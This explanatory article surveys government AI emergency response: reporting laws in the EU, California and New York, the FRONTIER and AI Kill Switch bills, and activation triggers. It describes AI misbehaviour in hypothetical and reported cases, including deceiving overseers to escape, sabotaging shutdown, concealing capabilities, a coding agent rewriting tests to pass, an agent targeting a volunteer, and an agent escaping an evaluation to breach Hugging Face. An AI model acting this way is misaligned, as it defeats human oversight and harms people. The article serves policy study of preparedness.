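# AI emergency response: reporting duties, activation triggers, lead bodies and hotlines

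## What an AI emergency is and what a response must do

AI emergency response is the work a government does when an artificial intelligence system becomes dangerous faster than ordinary regulation can deal with it. It includes warning officials, deciding that the matter is urgent, using legal powers, bringing the system under control, and contacting other companies and countries. Most states have had such arrangements for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks for decades. Nearly all of those for AI date from 2024 or later, and many exist only as bills or think-tank papers.

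An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or nearly does. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses a narrower definition, which counts only actual harm as an incident and calls potential harm a "hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The wider definition suits emergency planning better, because a government can do most before anyone is harmed. A serious incident is one that meets the threshold for mandatory reporting, which varies from law to law.

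An AI emergency is an AI incident, or a credible threat of one, that needs government action faster than ordinary regulation allows. This definition depends on urgency, whereas other fields tend to grade incidents by damage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, for instance, sorts attacks by severity, and "national cyber emergency" is one of its top three categories. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 204 of the 429 incidents in the Centre's 2025 review fell into those three. An AI emergency may need a response before it has harmed anyone. For example, if a thief copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), there may be only a few hours to act, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

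An example shows how the remaining terms fit together. In a scenario from Apollo Research (2025), an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, a developer discovers that someone is using its system to help create a biological weapon, and tells a government agency within 24 hours. Suppose the agency has a response plan, a written document that says who leads, who supports and what they do at each stage. The plan contains an activation trigger, a condition fixed in advance, such as credible evidence of help with a pathogen that spreads between people. The report meets that condition, so the agency calls in its biologists and AI specialists without first debating whether to. Ordering the company to suspend its product also requires a declaration, the formal act that finds an emergency to exist and so unlocks powers. A named official must make the declaration and answer for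 it. The company's logs then show that the user has accomplices abroad, so the government contacts its counterpart there over an incident channel, or hotline, which is an agreed line with named contacts for warning of serious incidents.

### The three scenarios of 2024

Much of the later discussion draws on three scenarios that Wasil, Smith and colleagues wrote for *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) to test the US federal government. They claimed only that the scenarios were plausible.

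The first scenario is a loss of control. A company puts a new model to work on its own AI research, which speeds up roughly tenfold. Tests suggest that the model can nearly deceive the scientists who oversee it and may soon be able to break out of its secure environment. Safety staff ask for a slower pace, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear a less careful rival. Within a few days to a few months, the system has outgrown its overseers' ability to control it, and earlier versions of it designed most of its safeguards. The scenario ends in a takeover, which the paper calls quite unlikely in that particular form. That matters little here because the response it describes comes well before the takeover. In the first 48 hours, the government halts development, secures the model's weights and convenes experts in AI and national security. Unlike the other scenarios, this one requires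 officials to overrule a company about its internal work on the basis of test results and employees' concerns, before anything has happened outside the company.

How many real events count as loss of control depends on the definition. Here, loss of control means that a system acts outside its developer's or operator's intent and they cannot readily stop it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, uses a similarly broad definition, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) keeps the term for cases where nobody controls the system and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A government that wrote this narrower definition into its emergency plan would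 not activate the plan for an agent that a developer brought back under control after a weekend of trying.

In the second scenario, the company has stopped development to build better safeguards when a foreign actor, probably with an insider's help, steals the model's weights. The thief may then lose control of the model or use it for attacks. Here the government needs its spies and diplomats more than its regulators. It has to learn of the plan before the theft, lock down the data centre, and perhaps disrupt the attacker's operations. After the theft, the government can't recall the weights, and any remedy requires dealing with everyone who holds a copy.

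The third case involves no theft. A company publishes a model's weights because its executives believe, based on tests, that the safeguards will hold. Some months later, somebody finds a cheap way to bypass them, and the model starts helping people design pathogens and evade the checks that suppliers run on orders for biological material. There is no operator for officials to give orders to. Unlike in the other two cases, Wasil and colleagues therefore call for a power to review or forbid the release of weights beforehand. If that fails, the remaining response is largely police work and public health.

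The paper proposes a response for only the first of the three scenarios. For theft and release, it discusses prevention instead, on the ground that nobody can "unrelease" a model. That is a fair point, but it leaves anyone designing an emergency plan without instructions for what to do after a theft or release. The same problem limits any scheme built around an order to shut a system down. Such an order fits the first scenario well, but in the other two it reaches only the copies that the original developer still runs.

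### How these emergencies differ from floods and cyberattacks

Unlike a flood, which the authorities can see, the hazard in an AI emergency sits inside a private company, along with most of the people who understand it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten incidents through an escalation procedure they had designed. They concluded that for most types of incident, the early signs are visible almost only to developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. A developer may see its model give dangerous help and never learn what came of it, while the authorities who could recognise the harm never saw the help. Ordinary cyberattacks also begin on private networks, but the company is the victim and generally wants the intruder out. In an AI emergency, the company's own product may be the hazard, and each measure the government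 asks for reduces its revenue or its lead over competitors.

Copies of one model can run in several countries at once, so a government may shut down every instance within its reach and still face the same system running elsewhere. According to Gruetzemacher, governments can deal with a system that has entrenched itself across borders only by coordinating or by acting on other states' territory without their consent.

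Accidents and attacks can also look alike. In one of the ten incidents, an AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Nobody identified the operator or the underlying model, so it is unclear whether a person had instructed the agent to do this. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because responders can rarely determine it at first assessment; they point out that the international health rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Gruetzemacher, by contrast, makes the choice of measures depend on something close to intent. He wants automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly if the trouble comes from many systems interacting too fast. If an AI system is deliberately working against its overseers, he wants graduated measures, from slowing the system to shutting it down, which officials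 keep in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. The two positions are compatible as long as a plan can start before anyone knows the cause. The first measure must then suit either cause, which favors one that is quick to apply and does not lift automatically.

Estimates of how much time there would be to respond vary. Wasil and colleagues expected the federal government to have days or weeks. Gruetzemacher warns that some events could move faster than people can make decisions, and draws on stock market trading halts and emergency shutdowns in nuclear reactors, which take effect before people confer. Both estimates are judgements about hypothetical cases. A committee that can meet within the hour would be enough for slower emergencies, but for faster ones somebody must have settled the first step, and the authority to take it, in advance.

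### Incident command and unified command

Incident command, the method American emergency services use, is the useful standard for judging who would run such a response. It puts one commander in charge and defines a fixed set of roles, with more of them filled as the event grows. Officers for public information, safety and liaison advise the commander, and four sections handle operations, planning, logistics and finance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches the method as part of a national system for incidents of every size, from traffic accidents to major disasters. According to FEMA's *Course Introduction*, that system evolved from one that Californian firefighting agencies began in the 1970s. The method lets strangers work together at short notice because each arrives knowing the roles and whom to report to.

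A single commander works only if one body has authority over the whole event. Where no such body exists, FEMA's *Unified Command* has several bodies approve objectives jointly while each keeps its own legal authority. They share one action plan and one system for ordering resources, and each stays accountable for its own people. A company can also take part. In Shell's *Unified Command Organization*, a page of the oil company's incident handbook, the commander from the company responsible for the incident sits beside national, state, tribal and local coordinators, and every representative must have authority to commit their organisation's resources. That is a precedent for including a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, but a weaker one for a command shared by rival developers or by two governments with no law in common. Unified command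 depends on agreement, so anyone who proposes it in those cases should be able to say who sets the objectives when the partners disagree and whether their representatives can commit resources.

### The tasks in order

Gruetzemacher divides the work into detection, verification, containment, neutralisation and recovery, close to the standard sequence for cyber incidents. Wasil and colleagues add escalation, the passage of a warning to someone senior enough to act. Neither sequence has a separate place for the legal act of declaring an emergency, which a government cannot skip if it means to compel a company. With that put in, the order is roughly this:

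1. Detect the danger and report it. In most cases the developer has to do both.
2. Verify the report, as far as time allows. Gruetzemacher wants a response that still functions when detection and verification have gone badly.
3. Escalate. A junior official may not know whom to tell, and a senior one may dismiss a capability that does not sound dangerous. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.
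4. Declare the emergency, if the response needs powers that officials do not ordinarily hold.
5. Establish command: who leads, and towards what objectives.
6. Contain the system, by stopping it directly or by cutting off the computing, networks or power on which it depends.
7. Warn other developers and other governments. This often belongs earlier, since, as *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* stresses, a late warning forfeits the benefit of containing the danger together.
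8. Neutralise the threat before relaxing containment. A system may have left dormant copies behind, and lifting the restrictions too soon would return everyone to the start.
9. Restore what the incident broke, and what the response broke. Cutting a region's network or power would do serious harm of its own.
10. Review what happened and change the plan.

Preparation comes before all ten. China's Emergency Response Law includes it in the first of four phases, before early warning, response and recovery, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses how ready governments are, and checks for a plan that covers AI, explicit coordination between agencies, and exercises with AI scenarios held since 2024.

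### From proposals to bills and agreements

Wasil and colleagues published their scenarios in July 2024. That September an international group of AI experts, including the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang, called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI emergencies at national level. In July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan, which mandates federal incident-response frameworks. On 25 September the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Four days later California's governor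 approved SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents.

Legislators found reporting the easiest part to enact. California, New York and the EU have all passed laws requiring it, but The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, objects that "reporting is not response" and that no US federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous threshold. Bills in 2026 began to go further. A June draft of the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would send developers' reports to the US Secretary of Commerce. On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in a breach of the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment,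 backed by British MPs, that would create a comparable power over data centres. On 25 September 2026, the United States announced an AI-incident channel with China.

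## Getting the warning: duties to report serious incidents

A government that relies on developers for its first warning has to tell them what to report, to whom and how fast. The laws of the EU, California and New York differ on all three and leave a wide gap in what must be reported. In December 2026, someone could steal a copy of an American company's most capable model without the company having to report it to any American authority under these laws, because New York's law will not yet have taken effect and California's covers a theft only once someone has been hurt.

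### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act uses one definition for its reporting duties. Under Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes in full, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
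- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The duty to report arises only after one of the listed events has happened. A system that almost wrecked a power station would not have caused a serious incident under this definition.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticized these terms as vague, and the Commission wrote its draft partly in response. The draft includes indirect harm, such as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. It reads the clause on rights as covering only large-scale and significant interference. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count.

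The word "irreversible" matters most for emergency planning. The draft's examples include physical infrastructure that must be rebuilt and records that cannot be restored. An AI system that blacked out a city for two days but left the equipment intact would probably fail the infrastructure test, and would count as a serious incident only if people had died or been seriously harmed. If a provider cannot yet tell whether the damage is permanent, the draft still calls for an initial report.

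### High-risk systems: a duty with nothing to apply to

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which the Act singles out because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or because they are safety parts of regulated products. The duty to report falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, of the country where the incident occurred. It must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms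 people's shared interests in several member states.

The provider must also investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. The Commission's draft counts software updates and changes to log files as possible alterations. A company that wants to change its system at once therefore has a reason to notify within hours rather than on the fifteenth day.

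Article 73 has been in force since 2 August 2026, but as of December 2026 it appears to cover no systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since July, kept that starting date but postponed the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety parts of products. The Omnibus does not spell out the consequence for Article 73, but this is the natural reading of its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law. Even after those dates, systems already on the market will mostly stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly.

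The Omnibus also changed who will receive incident reports. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, will directly receive reports about systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, and about systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office must then promptly inform the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If such a system fails in Poland and its provider's representative is in Ireland, the AI Office receives the report and informs the Irish authority, while the Polish authority has to rely on the EU's general procedures for sharing product warnings.

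Member states set the penalties for most providers that fail to report. For providers under the AI Office, the Omnibus extends the Act's main tier of fines (up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover) to breaches of any provision that applies to them.

### General-purpose models: a duty in force without a number

Article 55 requires frontier developers, as providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most capable ones), to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The National Law Review notes that the Omnibus did not change this duty. According to the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the chapter containing Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to fine these providers, again up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, took effect a year later.

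"Without undue delay" leaves companies a good deal of room for interpretation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific deadlines, but only for companies that choose to sign it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories commit to sending a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, updating it every four weeks, and filing a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They also agree to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of incidents, and to give users and outside developers a clear way to report them.

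act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, lists reporting limits of two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the remaining harms. The five-day category expressly includes the exfiltration of model weights (their unauthorised removal from the developer's systems). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the same two-day and five-day limits and attributes both to the Act, but Article 73 contains no five-day limit.

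Because of this difference, a company that had not signed the code could argue that a theft of model weights is not a serious incident if it has not yet harmed anyone. Article 3(49) does not list such theft among its harms, and its definition refers to AI systems rather than models. The Commission's draft guidance does not settle the question because it does not address Article 55.

### California, New York and the federal bill

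California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers every frontier developer, which it defines as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As signed, it defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
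- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

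New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee them, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed counted a theft of model weights as an incident if it gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. Later amendments moved the act towards California's wording, which includes an injury condition. Whether a theft without injury still counts depends on how much of that condition the amendments adopted, and developers need to settle this with New York's regulator before the act takes effect.

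The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal duty to report. It borrows California's list of incidents but drops the injury requirement for theft and loss of control. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four triggers therefore require no harm. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The bill does not define "loss of control", so researchers' disagreement over the term would become a dispute over who has to report.

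The bill would require a frontier developer to report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a report one week late could cost up to $7 million. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to PYMNTS, Senator Moran has proposed separate legislation on incident reporting alone, which he believes could more easily win bipartisan support.

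### The deadlines compared

| Source of the duty | Incident | Deadline | Who hears | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Critical infrastructure; widespread infringement | 2 days | National authority, or AI Office for some providers | In force, but no system yet classified as high-risk |
| | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Same | Same |
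| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office | Applies to signatories |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days | AI Office | Same |
| | Death | 10 days | AI Office | Same |
| | Other listed harms | 15 days | AI Office | Same |
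| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or other appropriate authority | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | State, through the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce | Bill |
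| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Law enforcement | Bill |

The starting point of each period matters as much as its length. New York's 72 hours, as the governor's office described them, begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that takes three weeks to decide has three weeks and three days in total to report. The federal FRONTIER Act's deadline is much harder to delay, because its 72 hours begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A regulator could count from when the company's engineers learned those facts, whatever its lawyers decided later.

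### A theft discovered on a Monday

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026 a developer in California finds that a copy of its model's weights has left its systems. The model is large enough to fall under every law above and is on sale in Europe, and the company has signed the EU's code. Nobody has been hurt, and the company does not know who has the copy.

The company must report the theft to the AI Office in Brussels by Saturday 12 December, under the code's five-day limit. If it had not signed the code, it could argue that Article 55 required no report until the theft led to one of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Article 73 does not require a report to national authorities in Europe.

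California's Office of Emergency Services might never be told about the theft, because SB 53 counts it as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the company finds that the model arranged its own escape by deceiving the people who monitored it, that could be a critical safety incident even without an injury. The company would then have to report it by Tuesday 22 December if it discovered this the same morning. It is less clear whether the company would have to report within 24 hours if it had evidence that the thief was about to use the model to kill people. That duty applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death, and the theft may not be a critical safety incident until someone is injured.

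The company does not have to report to New York, because the state's act takes effect 25 days later. If the company made the same discovery on Monday 4 January 2027 and accepted at once that an incident had occurred, it would have to report to the state by 09:00 on Thursday, provided that the amended definition covers a theft without injury.

No federal law in this group requires the company to tell the federal government. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, the company would have had to tell the Under Secretary by 09:00 on Thursday 10 December. It would also have had to tell the police by 09:00 on Tuesday if it had already found an imminent risk to life. The bill would not require it to tell the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's main body for testing frontier models, or any rival developer the thief might target next.

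The company might well call the FBI within the hour, since it is the victim of a crime. Voluntary reporting is much less dependable when the company's own model has misbehaved and only its staff witnessed it. Even the strictest of these rules would be slow for a theft, because 72 hours is more than enough time to get a stolen copy running.

### What the drafters had to choose

The outcome in the example depends mostly on whether a law requires harm before an incident must be reported. A harm threshold limits the number of reports, and the Commission's draft defends its narrow reading of the rights clause by arguing that authorities would otherwise receive information that called for no action. That is sensible for recruitment software, where one bad decision seldom demands a response within days, but not for stolen weights or an escaped agent, where the time to act is before anyone is hurt.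 The FRONTIER Act handles this better than SB 53 because it lists a few dangerous events that must be reported even if they cause no harm, while still excluding most ordinary malfunctions.

Lawmakers must also decide whether reporting duties cover a model before its release. Article 73 applies to systems on the EU market, and the Act defines a provider partly as someone who places something on the market or puts it into service, so a developer could argue that a model used only by its own researchers is exempt from reporting. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, the government has to step in while the danger is still inside the company. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover models in internal use. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require developers to state in their reports whether an incident involved such use. It would also require large developers to send the Under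 Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal models, normally every three months.

The more detail a first report requires, the longer it takes to file. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report with the rest to follow. The FRONTIER Act requires only the date, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, plus whatever the Under Secretary adds by regulation. Signatories of the EU code have more to supply, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Nobody will have that analysis on the second day, but the four-weekly updates leave time for it. According to act legal, one would expect the reporting template to have a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An official could then tell whether a blank space means "unknown" or "none".

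The FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports largely confidential, which makes companies more willing to write candidly. Only staff with a specific need to know could see a report, and the Under Secretary's annual account to Congress and the President, first due by January 2028, would have to use anonymous, aggregated information. However, a rival company with the same weakness would learn nothing until someone decided to warn it, and the bill's reporting provisions do not require anyone to do so.

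The choice of recipient also determines what expertise the report's readers have. California sends reports to people who run disaster responses and may know little about AI models. New York sends them to a financial regulator, and the federal bill would send them to a new AI security official, who would have to build contacts with emergency services from scratch. A single recipient is easier for the company and makes one official accountable, provided that the official must pass the report on. The FRONTIER Act also provides copies to state attorneys general who ask for them, but they are prosecutors, and a governor who needed to prepare hospitals would have to learn of the incident from one of them or from the federal government.

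All these duties rely chiefly on the developer to notice and report its own incidents. The FRONTIER Act would add two other sources of warnings. Members of the public could report confidentially, although the Under Secretary would not have to read their reports. The largest developers would also have to employ an independent verification organisation, a licensed outside assessor. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an assessor that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

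### Is reporting a response?

The Future Society's objection that reporting is not response concerns what the recipients of reports do. Of the texts, Article 73 meets this objection best. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification, under the EU's general rules for products, and must tell the Commission about the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. The Omnibus also applies the seven-day rule to the AI Office for the systems it supervises. But the duty covers no system before December 2027, and a power grid disruption could last nine days before the deadlines for both reporting and acting had passed. Product law also works mainly through market withdrawals and recalls, which do nothing about a stolen copy of a system.

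Article 55 sets no deadline for the AI Office to act on a report about a general-purpose model. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies or other state bodies. The FRONTIER Act would also require the Under Secretary to review every developer's report, with no deadline. The bill includes a power to suspend a dangerous model, and an outside assessor's referral goes to the Secretary expressly so that the Secretary can consider using it. If a developer itself reports that it has lost control of its weights, the bill requires a review but doesn't direct the Secretary to consider suspension.

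The objection is right about the United States, and about the models that matter most in Europe. But the duties still have value. The Commission describes reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns, and no one can respond to a theft they have not heard of. A modest addition to the law would deal with much of the problem by requiring the recipient to acknowledge a report within hours and to record whether it meets an activation trigger. Someone would then have to decide by a known time whether to act.

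### Developers' objections

Companies' first complaint is about duplicate reports. If the stolen model in the example went on to injure someone, its developer could have to report to the AI Office, California and, from January, New York, each with its own form and deadline. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act share the concern. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters contrasts the bill's uniform standards with a patchwork of fifty state laws. The bill would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets.

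Lawmakers can reduce overlap between reporting duties without replacing state laws. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal standard that developers may meet instead of the state's own. For medical devices and certain systems already subject to equivalent EU duties, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. In *AI Act* (2025), the notice that opened consultation on the draft guidance, the European Commission asked companies for examples of how the various regimes interact. Replacing state laws could also leave a gap in reporting, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set up a channel for reports. If the state duties lapsed on the day of enactment, there might be no one in the United States required to receive a warning during that period.

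Legal exposure is a more substantial worry. A report shows what the company knew and when, and a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it as evidence. According to act legal, a report under the EU rules is not an admission of wrongdoing. The federal bill's confidentiality rules keep reports from the public, but an attorney general who has opted in may read them and sue over breaches of the reporting rules. To encourage candour in the first hours, legislators could bar the use of an initial report as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation. The company would still be liable for what it did, but would risk little by reporting quickly.

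The remaining complaint is that short deadlines produce premature notices. A company might report a breach on Wednesday and find on Friday that an employee had moved a file. The laws already allow for this: Article 73 permits an incomplete report, the FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend one, and a reasonable belief is enough to justify filing. A false alarm is therefore less of a burden on the developer than on the recipient. Daily penalties of $1 million encourage companies to report anything doubtful, and the Under Secretary would have to review all of it. An office with only a handful of technical staff could miss a serious report, which is a reason to pay for more technical staff before shortening the deadline further.

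## Deciding that an incident is an emergency: activation triggers

Most reports that reach a government will describe faults a developer can fix by itself. Officials use an activation trigger to decide which reports should start the response plan. Requiring deaths before activation would make false alarms rare but delay the response, while activating on a worrying test result would allow an earlier response but often call people in unnecessarily. Legislators in the United States and Britain drafted triggers in 2026, but both texts would probably fail to cover a person stealing a model's weights. The American text may also fail to cover the breach at Hugging Face that its sponsors cited when they introduced it.

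### What can set off a response

Deaths and financial losses make the clearest triggers because officials can check the numbers. For example, Gomez and colleagues report that DORA, the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, classifies a failure as major if it hits a critical service and crosses thresholds such as 10% of users, 24 hours or €100,000 in losses. But like reporting duties that apply only after harm, these triggers activate late. They also exclude harm below the threshold. Gomez and colleagues note that a breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would not approach the catastrophic-risk threshold that California's law shares with the FRONTIER Act.

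A trigger can depend instead on what the system does, such as resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions or getting hold of its own weights. It can then fire before the system harms anyone. The International Health Regulations use a similar trigger for disease, requiring states to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox or SARS, however few people are ill. But concealment has no equivalent of the laboratory test for smallpox. A model that leaves a step out of its log may be hiding the step or may have a bug. A company that monitors its models less closely will also find fewer incidents to report.

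Tests of what a model can do give the earliest warning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes a framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI that sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as unacceptable risks. One red line is a model that makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire. Crossing a line calls for extra safeguards or limits on release. This is the right kind of response because a capability is a lasting property of a model. If crossing a line also activated an emergency plan, the plan would soon be running all the time, since later models would cross it too. Test results are better suited to decisions about release and security than to activating an emergency plan, unless they suggest that a particular model is about to escape.

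Some harms are apparent only when incidents are considered together. At its peak in January 2026, xAI's model Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but no single image would have triggered an emergency response. Gomez and colleagues propose assessing incidents together if they share a root cause and fall within a set period: about 30 days for a common technical component, 60 for a similar kind of deployment or user group, and 90 for the same behaviour in different companies' models. A company can check for the first kind of link itself, but the other two require a central body that sees every company's reports.

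A pattern trigger fails when the harm is continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, enough to meet most thresholds every week. Gomez and colleagues propose acting on an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. This is sensible, but it requires a reliable baseline, and developers hold most of the data needed to establish one.

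The law can also leave the decision to an official's judgement. An official can respond to an event that no drafter foresaw, and can combine several weak signals that would each fall short of a threshold. But the official may also act for the wrong reasons, or lose a day hesitating. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers the proposed American power "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve a cyber intrusion. A precise list of triggering events is one defence against such misuse.

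### The "covered incident" in the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill before the U.S. Congress lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of four events qualifies:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
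- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of the last are a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, alters its safety restrictions without permission, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

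Only the second event requires harm, so a system that blocks a shutdown command meets the "has occurred" condition immediately, even if it has hurt nobody. The first item doesn't require the interference to come from the system, so an employee obstructing a shutdown might also count.

The bill's wording on covered incidents leaves out credible threats. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a power over systems that "pose a risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill's text does not go that far. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, tests suggest that a model may soon be able to break out. That would not be a covered incident unless the model had already hidden something or pursued a goal of its own. The bill mentions "credible risk" in a passage on the graduated measures that companies might have to keep ready. A company might therefore need the means to slow its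 system down at this stage, but the Secretary could not order it to slow the system.

The bill has a second gap, because it covers a system that obtains its own weights but not a person who steals them. The Californian developer whose weights were stolen would have no covered incident until the stolen copy did something on the bill's list.

The definition is otherwise very wide, because a loss-of-control scenario has no minimum severity. If a company asks a coding agent to repair a program and the agent rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. The same goes for the agent that publicly attacked a software volunteer, provided no one had told it to and its model was large enough for the bill to apply. Under Gomez and colleagues' procedure, that case warranted only an alert. The Secretary's order must be proportionate, which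 protects companies from a shutdown over a minor event, but they would still have to report every such event. They would have 15 days to report, so the Secretary might learn of a real loss of control two weeks late.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The sponsors said the bill was meant to address the incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. But the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside an OpenAI evaluation, with a model the company had not released.

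The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that is controlled, realistic and adversarial. A government lawyer could answer that the test ended when the agent left the controlled environment and reached another company's servers. OpenAI's lawyer would have the stronger argument, because the bill also refers to "other structured testing", which must include tests that lack one of those features, such as control.

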